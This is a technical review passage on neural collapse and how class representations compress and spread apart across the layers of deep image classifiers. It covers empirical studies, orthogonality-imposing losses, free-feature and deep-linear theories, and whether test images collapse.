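In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) trained convolutional networks of various depths on CIFAR-10, with 400 filters in every hidden layer. At each layer, they assigned each training image to the class with the nearest mean. They defined the effective depth as the first layer at which this rule's error fell below a chosen tolerance. In networks with at least eight hidden layers, the rule was right for almost all training images from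 the eighth layer on. Adding layers barely changed where this happened, and the effective depth also varied little across five sets of starting weights.

In a ten-layer network with a tolerance of 2 per cent, shuffling either 10 or 25 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels raised the effective depth from 5 to 6. In a narrower network trained on MNIST, with a tolerance of 1 per cent, shuffling only 2 per cent of the labels raised it from 5 to 10. The effective depth therefore depends on how hard the labels are to fit and, probably, on how wide the network's layers are.

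Masarczyk and colleagues found the same with linear probes. In fully connected networks of different depths trained on CIFAR-10, probes at the fourth layer came close to the final accuracy, whatever the total depth. They call the remaining layers the tunnel. The tunnel began at layer 8 in a VGG-19 trained on 30 of the CIFAR-100 classes and at layer 9 in one trained on all 100. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, it began at layer 19 with three classes and at layer 21 with all ten.

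Agreement between the nearest class mean and the network's prediction increases more gradually in residual networks. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, counted disagreements between the two, as Parker and colleagues did. The table shows these disagreements as a percentage of test images at the end of training.

| Data set | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | After average pooling |
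|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.6 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26.4 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.9 | 40.8 | 25.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 69.8 | 58.6 | 37.8 | 5.2 |

The CIFAR-100 network is a ResNet-50 and the others are ResNet-18s. The CIFAR-100 network's largest drop, from 37.8 to 5.2 per cent, comes from average pooling, which has no weights to train and only averages each filter's output over all positions in the picture. Much of the spread around the class means in the fourth stage must therefore come from differences in where features appear, which averaging removes.

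The CIFAR-100 network was right on only 53 per cent of test images, so by agreeing with it, the nearest class mean also reproduced many of its mistakes. Ben-Shaul and Dekel also conjecture that disagreement keeps falling at every layer after the network has fitted its training images. Their results mostly fit this, but at the fourth stage, disagreement rose from 9.2 to 10.2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

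It is less clear whether the extra layers keep changing the angles, because these three studies measured accuracy, distances and variance instead. Masarczyk and colleagues saw class means move further apart inside the tunnel, but doubling every activation would double those distances without changing any angle. They also found that in VGG-19 the number of directions with appreciable variance fell to about the number of classes, which would happen whether the class means formed a simplex or were unevenly spaced. There is better evidence from Parker and colleagues, who found that the angles usually keep approaching the simplex angle up to the last layers, and from Hoyt and Owen's VGG, where the angle between cars and trucks changed late in the network. These findings suggest that the angles often keep changing past the layer where a linear readout could already separate the classes.

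A network trained with a tunnel depends on it. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers of a trained VGG-19 to their starting weights, accuracy dropped sharply. But shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full one, provided they had at least as many layers as the original had before its tunnel.

### What the extra layers cost on new data

The extra layers barely change the error on new images of the same classes. In networks with 100 filters per layer, Galanti and colleagues measured a CIFAR-10 test error of 26.6 per cent with 16 hidden layers and 26.5 per cent with 20. On Fashion-MNIST the error was 9.96 per cent with 10, 12 or 15 layers.

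Masarczyk and colleagues found a different pattern for new classes when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitted linear probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the number of directions still in use.

In another experiment, they trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and tried to recover the first task by fitting a new readout. The readout reached 74.4 per cent on the first five classes when attached directly before the tunnel, but only 56.1 per cent when attached after a tunnel, even though that tunnel had been trained on those same classes.

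The tunnel probably discards differences that do not help with the training classes but would help with others. The clouds contract in the same layers, which alone could remove this useful variation, so the angles between class means need not be responsible. The result may also matter less for harder tasks, which leave fewer layers for a tunnel. On CIFAR-100, the probes in a ResNet-34 reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy only at layer 29 of 34.

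### Losses that impose orthogonal classes

A more direct test is to demand orthogonal classes during training and see what happens to accuracy. OLÉ (Orthogonal Low-rank Embedding), the 2017 method of Lezama and colleagues, does this by adding a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

OLÉ loss = sum over classes of max(Δ, ‖X_c‖) - ‖X‖

X is the matrix of last-layer representations for one batch, and X_c is the part for class c. The bars stand for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is larger when the vectors spread over more directions. The first part of the loss pushes each class toward fewer directions, while the second pushes the batch as a whole toward more. The floor Δ, set to 1 in the paper, removes the incentive to shrink all representations to zero.

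Suppose a batch contains one unit vector from each of two classes, with cosine c between them. The class terms add up to 2, and the norm of the whole batch is √(1 + c) + √(1 - c). The loss is therefore 0.59 if the vectors are parallel, 0.31 if their cosine is 0.9 and 0 if they are orthogonal.

With this loss, the angles between a VGG-16's features for CIFAR-10 validation images were mostly near 0 degrees within a class and near 90 degrees between classes. The features were taken after a ReLU and not centred, so no angle could exceed 90 degrees. Under ordinary training, features of the same class were more spread out, and those of different classes were not always orthogonal.

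The following error rates are averages over five runs, with the strength of the added loss chosen on held-out training images.

| Data set and network | Ordinary loss, % error | With OLÉ, % error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 8.23 | 7.22 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered copies of the images, VGG-19 | 7.37 | 7.13 |
| CIFAR-100 with altered copies, 110-layer residual network | 23.01 | 22.80 |
| STL-10, small convolutional network | 28.68 | 25.42 |
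| Faces of 500 people, VGG-FACE | 2.49 | 1.55 |

The gains are largest where training images are scarce, as in STL-10, with 500 per class, and the face data set, with about 91 per person. On CIFAR-100 the difference is within the variation between runs. The face network was also better at detecting when a picture showed none of the 500 people it was trained to identify, and about as good as before at judging whether two pictures of other people showed the same person. Compact, orthogonal classes therefore do not always make a network worse on new classes, although the comparison covers only one pretrained network with a short period of further training.

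OLÉ changes both the angles between classes and the spread within them, so its gains cannot be attributed to orthogonality alone. Ben-Shaul and Dekel tested a loss that acts only on the spread, by penalising the squared distance between each image and its class mean in the current batch at one or more layers. Accuracy rose from 53.3 to 54.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 54.1 to 56.7 per cent on STL-10, but only from 81.0 to 81.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. Less spread within classes may therefore explain part of OLÉ's benefit. The gains Ben-Shaul and Dekel report are probably somewhat overstated, because they tuned the loss on the test images.

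Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, go further and fix the class directions before training starts. The method gives each class its own block of m coordinates, which no other class shares. The class's anchor has the value 1/√m in its own block and zero elsewhere, so all anchors have length 1 and every pair is exactly orthogonal. The network turns a picture into a vector z, also of length 1, and the score for class c is minus the distance from z to that class's anchor. Since

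squared distance = 2 - 2(z · anchor)

the highest score goes to the anchor at the smallest angle to z. Training minimises ordinary cross-entropy on these scores, with no extra loss terms, and only the network's weights change.

The scores have a narrow range, so the loss continues to adjust the angles, pulling pictures towards their anchors long after the network classifies them correctly. With 200 classes, a picture exactly on its anchor has a score of 0 for the correct class and -√2 for each of the others, and softmax gives the correct class a probability of only about 2 per cent.

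Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on five datasets of closely related classes, covering birds, cars, pets, dog breeds and flowers. It was consistently more accurate than ordinary convolutional networks with the same backbone. But OPAL also makes its coordinates compete for each position in the image and keeps only each coordinate's strongest response, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of orthogonal anchors.

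Both methods show that a classifier can be accurate when its classes are orthogonal, even when two classes look much alike. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training. OLÉ needed an extra loss term to get angles near 90 degrees throughout, which suggests that cross-entropy alone leaves some angles smaller, at least in that VGG-16. OPAL's anchors are orthogonal by construction, so they can't show which angles a network would learn without them. Testing whether orthogonality matters would require training the same network with anchors fixed at 60 degrees and at 90, while keeping the spread within each class the same.

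## Theories of why class directions spread apart

Researchers can explain the arrangement of class means in the last layer much better than how earlier layers produce it. Under a few strong assumptions, the simplex arrangement minimises the loss when training continues long enough. For the intermediate layers, several theories derive how fast within-class variation shrinks with depth, but they assume that the classes are nearly orthogonal or that every pair of classes is equally similar.

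### Neural collapse in the last layer

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) identified neural collapse by training 480 networks, using three designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven data sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet). For each of the 21 combinations, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, and kept the network with the lowest final test error. The loss was cross-entropy with weight decay, a small penalty on the squared weights. They trained the networks for 300 or 350 epochs, continuing after the networks had fitted practically all their training images.

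During that late phase, the last layer before the readout changed in four ways:

- Within-class variation shrank towards zero, so the training images of each class converged on their class mean.
- The centred class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of -1/(K-1) for every pair.
- The readout's weight vector for each class became parallel to the centred mean of that class.
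- The network's decision came to match a simpler rule, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

The nearest-mean rule follows because the class means have equal lengths and each class's weight vector is parallel to its mean. Among means of equal length, the one with the largest dot product with a representation is also the closest to it.

In a fully collapsed network, every class is equally far from every other class. Trained networks approach this state without reaching it. In ResNet152, for example, the density peaks form a tree because some classes are closer together than others.

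The value -1/(K-1) comes from geometry alone. Take any K vectors of length 1 and expand the squared length of their sum:

0 ≤ |u₁ + ... + u_K|² = K + (sum of the cosines over all K(K-1) ordered pairs)

The average cosine is therefore at least -1/(K-1), which is the average for any centred vectors of equal length. The largest cosine cannot be smaller than the average, so the closest pair in any set of K directions has a cosine of at least -1/(K-1). It reaches this limit only if every other pair has the same cosine, which makes the arrangement a simplex, so no other arrangement keeps its closest pair as far apart.

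### Why the loss favours equal spacing

Geometry limits how far apart class directions can spread but doesn't explain why training approaches that limit. Most explanations use a model that *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced. The model leaves out all the layers before the last one and treats each training image's last-layer representation as a set of numbers that training can adjust freely. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) justifies this simplification on the grounds that large networks have enough capacity to produce almost any last-layer representation. In the model, training adjusts the representations and the readout weights together, with a penalty on the squared size of both.

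In this free-feature model, each class must collapse to a point at the minimum. If the images of a class had different representations, replacing each representation with the class mean would lower the penalty without raising the total loss, because the loss is convex in the representations.

The angles between class means depend on which scores minimize the loss. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, solved the model for squared error, with a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The loss is lowest when each class's weight vector is parallel to its class mean. The score for "truck" on a car image is then proportional to the dot product of the car and truck means. The target for that score is 0, so the two means are orthogonal.

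Tirer and Bruna prove that every minimum has this form, with class means of equal length, unless the penalty is so strong that setting everything to zero gives a lower total loss. One of their tests had four classes, 50 images per class and penalty strengths of 0.005. By their formula, the score for the correct class is then 0.86 instead of 1, and all the other scores are exactly 0. The correct class scores below 1 because lengthening the vectors to raise its score further would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error.

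The result changes if the readout can also add a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. The best constant is the average target, 1/K. The dot products then only have to supply what is left, which is 1 - 1/K for the correct class and -1/K for each of the others. The cosine between two class means is the ratio of these numbers:

(-1/K) / (1 - 1/K) = -1/(K-1)

With ten classes, the remaining targets are 0.9 and -0.1, and the cosine between any two classes is -0.111. The class means form a simplex arrangement even before centring.

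In earlier proofs for cross-entropy, the class directions form a simplex with or without a bias. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so correct and incorrect scores of 0.9 and -0.1 give the same probabilities as scores of 1 and 0. The lower scores allow a smaller penalty, however, because the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the nuclear norm of the table of scores, which has one row and one column per class. With ten classes, this norm is 9 for the lower scores and 10 for the higher ones.

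### Right angles after a ReLU

Representations that have passed through a ReLU cannot form a simplex arrangement before centring, because their cosines cannot be negative. To model this case, Tirer and Bruna added a layer of weights and a ReLU on top of the free features. For squared error without a bias, the class means after the ReLU are orthogonal at the minimum. Their proof also assumes that the ReLU leaves the nuclear norm unchanged at the minimum, which held in every numerical experiment they ran. Centring the class means turns them into a simplex arrangement, as in the earlier example with a shared offset.

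These derivations depend heavily on the penalty. Without it, the squared-error model has infinitely many minima, and Tirer and Bruna note that gradient descent from random starting values typically ends at one that has not collapsed. Real networks can collapse without an explicit penalty, so something else in training must sometimes have the same effect.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks for Orthogonally Separable Data* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves that this happens in a two-layer ReLU network that receives actual inputs. The proof assumes very small starting weights, infinitely small training steps, cross-entropy loss for more than two classes, and further conditions on the data and starting weights. The main condition is that any two images of the same class have a positive dot product and any two of different classes have a negative one.

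With two classes, the weight vector of each unit turns towards the images of one class while the weights are still small. Images of the other class have negative dot products with that vector, so the ReLU outputs zero for them. No unit is then active for both classes, which makes their representations orthogonal. Later training increases the margin between the classes and lines up the representations within each class.

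In this theorem, the images of a class end up on a single ray at different distances from the origin, rather than converging to a point. Hoyt and Owen's comets look more like such rays than like the tight clusters of full collapse. The resemblance is only suggestive, because their VGG has fifteen layers and CIFAR-10 photographs are far more varied than the theorem's inputs.

The theorem also cannot explain how angles widen, because it assumes that every pair of images from different classes has a negative dot product. The class means are therefore already more than 90 degrees apart in the input, and the ReLU layer reduces that angle to exactly 90 degrees.

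Free-feature models have a different limitation. They leave out the input images, so shuffling all the labels would not change the minimum. They therefore cannot explain why cats stay closer to dogs than to trucks, or why networks memorise shuffled labels mostly in their last layers. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) adds back some information about the data by requiring the representations to stay near a given set, such as those from an earlier layer. The resulting geometry lies between that of the earlier layer and full collapse, which is closer to what is observed in trained networks.

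### Several layers on top of free features

A free-feature model describes one layer, so it can describe changes with depth only if more layers are added after the free features. Tirer and Bruna first added a single linear layer. Both levels of representation then collapsed to orthogonal class means at the same time. This does not match trained networks, where within-class variation falls with depth and the full structure appears only near the end of the network. When they put a ReLU between the layers, the two levels behaved differently during training, much as they did in a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST.

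*Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert, 2023) extends the model to any number of ReLU layers. It proves that for two classes, squared error and a moderate penalty, every optimal solution shows collapse throughout these layers. Within-class variation is zero in every layer, and the two class means are orthogonal after each ReLU.

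Their proof turns the choice of weight matrices into a choice of singular values. At each layer, the two class means form a matrix with two singular values, and the objective splits into one part for each singular value. The two parts have the same form and the same single minimum, so the two singular values must be equal when the objective is minimized. This requires the class means to be orthogonal and equally long.

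Súkeník and colleagues also tested whether a real network can supply the free features assumed in the model. They trained the upper layers on free features until they collapsed, froze those layers and attached them to a ResNet20 with random weights. When trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the ResNet20 learned to produce representations that restored the collapse. This supports the assumption that a network can reach such a state, although ordinary training does not start with collapsed upper layers.

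The restriction to two classes matters. The same three researchers returned to the question in a 2024 paper on neural collapse and low-rank bias, subtitled "Is deep neural collapse really optimal?" Penalizing the weights of many layers creates a low-rank bias, which is a tendency to use few directions.

A rough calculation shows why collapse could require larger weights than the alternatives. A layer that passes m orthogonal directions without shrinking them needs squared weights that add up to at least m. Ten orthogonal class means therefore require a sum of at least 10 per layer. Ten class means spaced evenly around a circle, with an offset that keeps all activations positive, span only three dimensions and require a sum of at least 3 per layer. A straight line can still separate any one of them from the other nine, so a later ReLU layer can give each class its own direction.

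That later step needs large weights because neighbours on the circle are close together. These weights add to the total penalty only once, while the circle reduces it by 7 in every earlier layer. With enough layers, the circle has the lower total penalty, and neighbouring class means on it are only 36 degrees apart after centring. There is no such reduction with two classes, because they need two directions in any case.

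Ordinary classifiers probably do not go this far. In the VGG-19 that Masarczyk and colleagues studied, the number of directions with appreciable variance fell to about the number of classes, not to a handful. Still, minimising a penalised loss does not by itself guarantee orthogonal class means in every late layer.

### Equal steps through trained networks

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a simple pattern in trained networks that a theory of intermediate layers should reproduce. They measured what they call separation fuzziness, the trace of the within-class covariance matrix multiplied by the pseudoinverse of the between-class covariance matrix. In plain terms, it divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance along each direction that separates the class means, then adds up the results. After ℓ layers,

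fuzziness ≈ ρ^ℓ × fuzziness of the input

with the same number ρ, smaller than 1, at every layer. He and Su trained fully connected ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST by three training methods. In all nine networks, the logarithm of the fuzziness fell almost exactly in a straight line with depth, with correlations between -0.997 and -1. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and was at about 2 per cent of its starting value after 19 layers.

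The pattern comes from training. In networks with random weights, the fuzziness may even rise with depth. Early in training, the layers near the input improve faster, and the later layers catch up afterwards. In another 20-layer network, the straight line began to appear at epoch 100 of 600. He and Su report that it appears earlier in training than neural collapse.

Fuzziness depends on the angles between class means as well as on the size of the clouds. Suppose three classes have a within-class variance of 1 in each of the two directions that separate their means. If the between-class variances in those directions are 99 and 1, the three means lie almost on a line and the fuzziness is 1.01. If both variances are 50, the means form an equilateral triangle and the fuzziness is 0.04. The size of the clouds and the total between-class variance are the same in both cases. The fall in fuzziness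 with depth could therefore come from shrinking clouds, from class means that spread more evenly, or from both.

Equal steps are hard to reconcile with the finding that networks separate their classes by about the same layer, however many layers follow. If a 10-layer and a 20-layer network started and ended at the same fuzziness, equal steps would mean that the 20-layer network took twice as many layers to reach any given level. The conflict may be partly due to one finding using error rate and the other using fuzziness. Once nearly every image is closest to its own class mean, the error rate has little room to fall, but the fuzziness can keep halving. Networks of different depths can also end at different levels of fuzziness. In He and Su's experiments, 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than 8-layer ones on Fashion-MNIST, and the best depth was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST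 and 12 for CIFAR-10.

The law describes measurements, and He and Su do not derive it. It fits fully connected networks slightly better than other designs, and in residual networks it applies to whole blocks instead of single layers. The *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* offers a simplified physical model of when the law should hold. In this model, the amounts of noise and nonlinearity determine whether all layers separate the data equally or whether the shallow or the deep layers separate it more. The model reproduces the overall behaviour but does not derive it from the network's equations.

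In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) examined each property of neural collapse at every layer of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They counted a layer as collapsed if within-class variance made up less than about 20 per cent of its total variance. In networks whose last layer collapsed, all the layers from some earlier layer onward had collapsed too.

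The class means approached a simplex arrangement only in the deepest layers. In earlier layers that had already collapsed, the angles between class means were still somewhat uneven, especially in the convolutional networks. Parker and colleagues also found that the angles keep changing after within-class variation has levelled off. A theory in which within-class collapse and the simplex arrangement appear in the same layer therefore leaves out part of this sequence.

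Rangamani and colleagues also found that, in the collapsed layers of the fully connected and residual networks, the weight matrix stretched K directions by nearly equal amounts and all other directions much less. The class means lay mostly within those K directions. Convolutional networks had the same structure in a weaker form.

### What linear layers can explain

A theory of deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, starts from weights of this kind. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such networks are a reasonable model of the later layers of a classifier. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with seven ReLU layers and one with three ReLU layers followed by four linear layers. In both networks, the first layers made the training classes almost linearly separable, and the remaining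 layers reduced the number of directions in use and moved the classes further apart. Linear layers can change the angles between classes, although they cannot make linearly inseparable classes separable.

Wang and colleagues follow two quantities from layer to layer:

compression = (total within-class variance) / (total between-class variance)

separation = 1 - (largest cosine between any two class means)

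The compression measure falls as each class's cloud of features shrinks relative to the distances between classes. Separation is 0 if any two class means are parallel and 1 if the most similar pair is orthogonal. It is calculated from uncentred class means, so an offset shared by all classes lowers it. Because separation depends only on the most similar pair, it can be low even when the average pair is well separated.

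They prove that each layer multiplies compression by roughly ε²/n^(1/L), where L is the number of layers, n is the number of images per class and ε is the factor by which a layer scales the weak directions. The mean of n nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 1/√n, so the network must stretch each class mean by about √n in total to produce a label vector of length 1. The theory assumes that every layer stretches the class means equally, by n^(1/2L), while scaling most within-class variation by only ε. Variances scale with the squares of these factors, which gives the ratio ε²/n^(1/L). With 500 images per class, ten layers and ε = 0.3, each layer reduces compression to about 5 per cent of its previous value.

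For separation, the theorem gives only a lower limit. Apart from a term that vanishes for large n, separation at layer ℓ is at least

1 - 32(θ + 4δ)(2 - (ℓ + 1)/L)

where θ measures how far the inputs are from being orthogonal vectors of length 1, and δ measures the mismatch between the weights of the last two layers. This limit rises linearly with depth. In experiments on nearly orthogonal inputs, the measured separation also rose roughly linearly, in both linear and ReLU networks. But a rising lower limit does not prove that separation itself must rise.

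The theorem assumes that the class means are already almost orthogonal in the input, which leaves almost no spreading to explain. It requires θ to be below 1/4 and the dot product of any two images to be at most θ divided by the total number of images. With ten classes, the cosine between any two class means in the input is therefore at most 0.026, so the angle between them is at least 88.5 degrees. If θ + 4δ is 0.005 in a ten-layer network, the theorem guarantees an angle of only about 73 degrees after the first layer and 81 degrees after the ninth, both smaller than the angle already present in the input.

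Wang and colleagues made this assumption to simplify the analysis, and they acknowledge that real data may violate it. In the early layers of trained image classifiers, class means are strongly correlated, so the theorem does not apply there. It might describe late layers that receive well-separated classes.

Linear layers can nevertheless widen the angles between strongly correlated classes, as a small calculation shows. Take the earlier example of a shared offset of length 3 and class-specific vectors of length 1, now with ten classes and one image each. The network has to turn these ten images into ten orthogonal label vectors of length 1. To do this, it must shrink the direction of their sum by a factor of √91, or about 9.5, and leave the differences between them unchanged. If the squared weights are as small as possible, every layer does an equal share of the shrinking. A five-layer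 network then produces these angles:

| Layer | Cosine between any two classes | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.90 | 26° |
| 1 | 0.78 | 39° |
| 2 | 0.58 | 54° |
| 3 | 0.34 | 70° |
| 4 | 0.13 | 83° |
| 5 (readout) | 0 | 90° |

Centring would hide this change because it removes the offset. The same calculation applies to contrasts that centring does not remove. For example, a large difference between all animals and all vehicles would also shrink step by step until it was no larger than any other difference between classes. In this case, labels that require orthogonal outputs and a penalty that spreads the change over the layers are enough to produce gradual widening. But the example has no within-class variation and no ReLUs, so it shows a possible mechanism without establishing that photograph classifiers work this way.

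### A law for depth and width

*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives the rate of compression from the training problem instead of from assumptions about the trained weights. Each layer has a feature kernel, which is the table of dot products between its representations of all training images. The theory treats the weights as random and calculates the most probable kernels given the labels.

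For a network with K classes and N units per layer, they find that each layer multiplies the ratio of within-class to between-class variation by the same factor:

ratio after ℓ layers = (ratio in the input) × (t_W / t_B)^ℓ

When the noise that the theory allows in the labels is small, the two factors are

t_W = 1 - K/N and t_B = 1 + (r - K)/N

Here r is the number of images per class divided by the strength of the class differences in the last kernel. The data and the architecture determine r through an equation that also contains the depth, so it cannot be set freely.

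With 256 units, five classes and r = 20, t_W is 0.980 and t_B is 1.059. Each layer then multiplies the ratio by about 0.926, and after 16 layers it is at 0.29 of its input value. Changing the width or the depth for the same data changes r as well:

| Units per layer | Layers | r | Factor per layer | Ratio after the last layer, relative to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 20 | 0.926 | 0.29 |
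| 512 | 16 | 26 | 0.951 | 0.45 |
| 512 | 32 | 20 | 0.962 | 0.29 |

In wide networks, the total compression depends on depth and width only through their ratio. Doubling the width weakens the compression, and doubling the depth as well restores it.

The factor is the same at every layer because of a conservation law. The theory pairs each kernel with a second table that describes how the labels push that kernel to change. From one layer to the next, class differences in the kernel grow by some factor, while the corresponding entry in the second table shrinks by the same factor. Their product, which determines how much the next layer changes the kernel, therefore stays constant. The same holds for within-class variation.

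Gawade and colleagues tested the law on linear networks trained with noisy gradient steps on four artificial classes. The ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first layers, then fell by the predicted factor.

The solution assumes a strong symmetry, in which the dot product of two different input images depends only on whether they belong to the same class. Every pair of classes is therefore equally similar, and the centred class means form a perfect simplex in the input and at every layer. The law describes how the class clouds shrink relative to the distances between them, but it cannot explain how the angles between class means widen, because the symmetry fixes them at the simplex value from the start. The symmetry also rules out rival classes, since no pair of classes can be more similar than another.

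One of their examples is a small artificial task with four classes whose inputs lack the symmetry. They solved approximate equations numerically for a non-linear network with three hidden layers of 256 units. The distance from the simplex arrangement fell with depth, both in the theory and in trained networks. The theory matched the trained networks best in the first hidden layer, and deeper layers collapsed more than it predicted. This is the closest any of these theories comes to predicting the widening from the data, although it gives numbers for one task instead of a general law.

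### Which parts of the sequence have a derivation

| Observation in trained networks | Derivation |
|---|---|
| Images of a class converge in the last layer | Yes, in free-feature models with a penalty |
| Centred class means form a simplex arrangement in the last layer | Yes, in the same models |
| Collapse extends to several ReLU layers | For two classes, on top of free features |
| Within-class variation shrinks by a constant factor per layer | For linear networks with nearly orthogonal or symmetric inputs |
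| Strongly correlated class means spread apart with depth | No general derivation in these papers |
| Class axes become orthogonal before the clouds separate | None in these papers |
| Similar classes separate at later layers than distinctive ones | None in these papers |

The approach lacks a derivation for class axes partly because of how it represents classes. A fully collapsed class is a single point, which has no direction of greatest variation, and the symmetric kernels of Gawade and colleagues spread within-class variation equally over many directions. Neither description can represent how the car and truck axes turn in Hoyt and Owen's VGG.

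Free-feature models and models with symmetric inputs treat all pairs of classes alike, so they can't explain why similar classes separate differently from dissimilar ones. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work on linear networks that explains why training separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. That work is about the order of learning during training, so it could explain why a network learns broad groups early, but not why a given pair of classes separates at a particular layer.

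## Overlap between classes whose directions are nearly orthogonal

In the deep layers of Hoyt and Owen's VGG, most pairs of classes point in nearly perpendicular directions. Hoyt and Owen report that the tails of the classes' comet-shaped clouds still overlap near the shared core for test images, while the tails for training images stop short of the core and stay apart. (Their sentence has "training" in both places, but the contrast makes sense only if the overlapping tails belong to the test images.) The difference is clearest at layer 50, in the tour of planes, cars, ships and trucks. The ResNet50 shows a much weaker difference, for pullovers at layer 153. Hoyt and Owen think the VGG is probably more overtrained, meaning that it fits its training images too closely.

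The VGG confuses cats and dogs more often than any other pair of classes. Out of 1,000 test images of each, it classified 88 cats as dogs and 68 dogs as cats. These 156 mistakes are almost a quarter of its 641 errors, and more than three times the number for cars and trucks. In the t-SNE plots, the cat and dog clusters stay connected up to layer 56. They are well separated at layer 60, the output, but one end of the dog cluster still contains some cats that the network labelled as dogs with high confidence.

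Some of the confusions are lopsided. The network classified 36 planes as ships but only 7 ships as planes. The angle between the two class directions is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference on its own.

### Perpendicular comets that meet at the core

In a simple model, two classes can overlap even though their directions are exactly orthogonal. The classes lie along perpendicular axes that start from the same origin. Each point has a position t along its own class's axis, drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 along both axes. The class means are at (5, 0) and (0, 5), so the cosine between them is 0, as is the cosine between the class axes.

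The best possible rule assigns each point to the class with the larger coordinate. A point lands on the wrong side if the difference between its two noise terms is greater than t. That difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the chance of an error at position t is Q(t/√2), where Q(x) is the share of a bell curve more than x standard deviations above its centre. The average over all positions is

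error rate = (√2 / 10) × 1/√(2π) ≈ 5.6 per cent

About 91 per cent of the errors come from points with t below 2. If every point had t = 5, the class means would be the same, but the error rate would be Q(3.54), or about 0.02 per cent.

If the axes of two classes are at an angle θ, a point at distance t from the core along one axis lies t × sin(θ/2) from the boundary between the classes. Near the core, this distance is close to zero whatever the angle, so a wider angle does little to reduce overlap there. The table gives the error rate for comets that reach the core and for comets that stop 3 units short of it.

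| Angle between the axes | Positions from 0 to 10 | Positions from 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 90° | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| 120° | 4.6% | 0.02% |
| 180° | 4.0% | 0.005% |

Even classes that point in opposite directions have an error rate of 4 per cent if both comets start at the core. The right-hand column resembles the VGG's training images, and the middle column resembles its test images. At 90 degrees, the error rates in these two columns differ by a factor of more than 40.

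The model explains uncertain errors near the core better than confident ones, because fewer than 1 in 100 of its wrongly assigned points lie more than 3 units out along the wrong axis. The cats at the end of the dog cluster need another explanation, perhaps that they look so much like dogs that the network places them far out in the dog direction.

### Whether test images collapse

Full neural collapse would remove the tails, but most measurements of collapse use training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether new images collapse too, and defined strong and weak test collapse. Strong test collapse means that every new image converges to the point for its correct class, while weak test collapse requires only that each new image converge to one of K points, whether or not it is the correct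 one.

Strong test collapse cannot be achieved in practice. Its definition covers training sets of every size, so a network trained on only ten images would have to classify new images as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible but does not prevent errors. One can produce it artificially by replacing each representation with a list of zeros and a single 1 in the position of the class the network predicts. The network would make the same mistakes as before, and a cat misclassified as a dog would have the same representation as a correctly classified dog.

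Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 until long after the networks had stopped making training errors. They divided the average squared distance of images from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. For training images, this ratio usually fell close to zero, though not for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. For test images, it did not become negligible for any combination of network and data set. The networks were trained without data augmentation, which probably made the gap between training and test images larger than it would be in ordinary practice.

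When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images for a ResNet18 from 12,500 to 50,000, the test ratio fell and the training ratio rose. They expect the training ratio would reach zero for every training set size if training continued forever. The fall in the test ratio fits a theorem in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) that limits the difference between within-class variance on the training images and on all images of the same kind. The limit shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training images per class, so four times as many images halve it.

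The gap is also large for a network trained on a harder data set, Mini-ImageNet, which is a reduced version of ImageNet. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) measured the variance of two classes relative to the squared distance between their means. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), this ratio was about ten times as large for test images as for training images.

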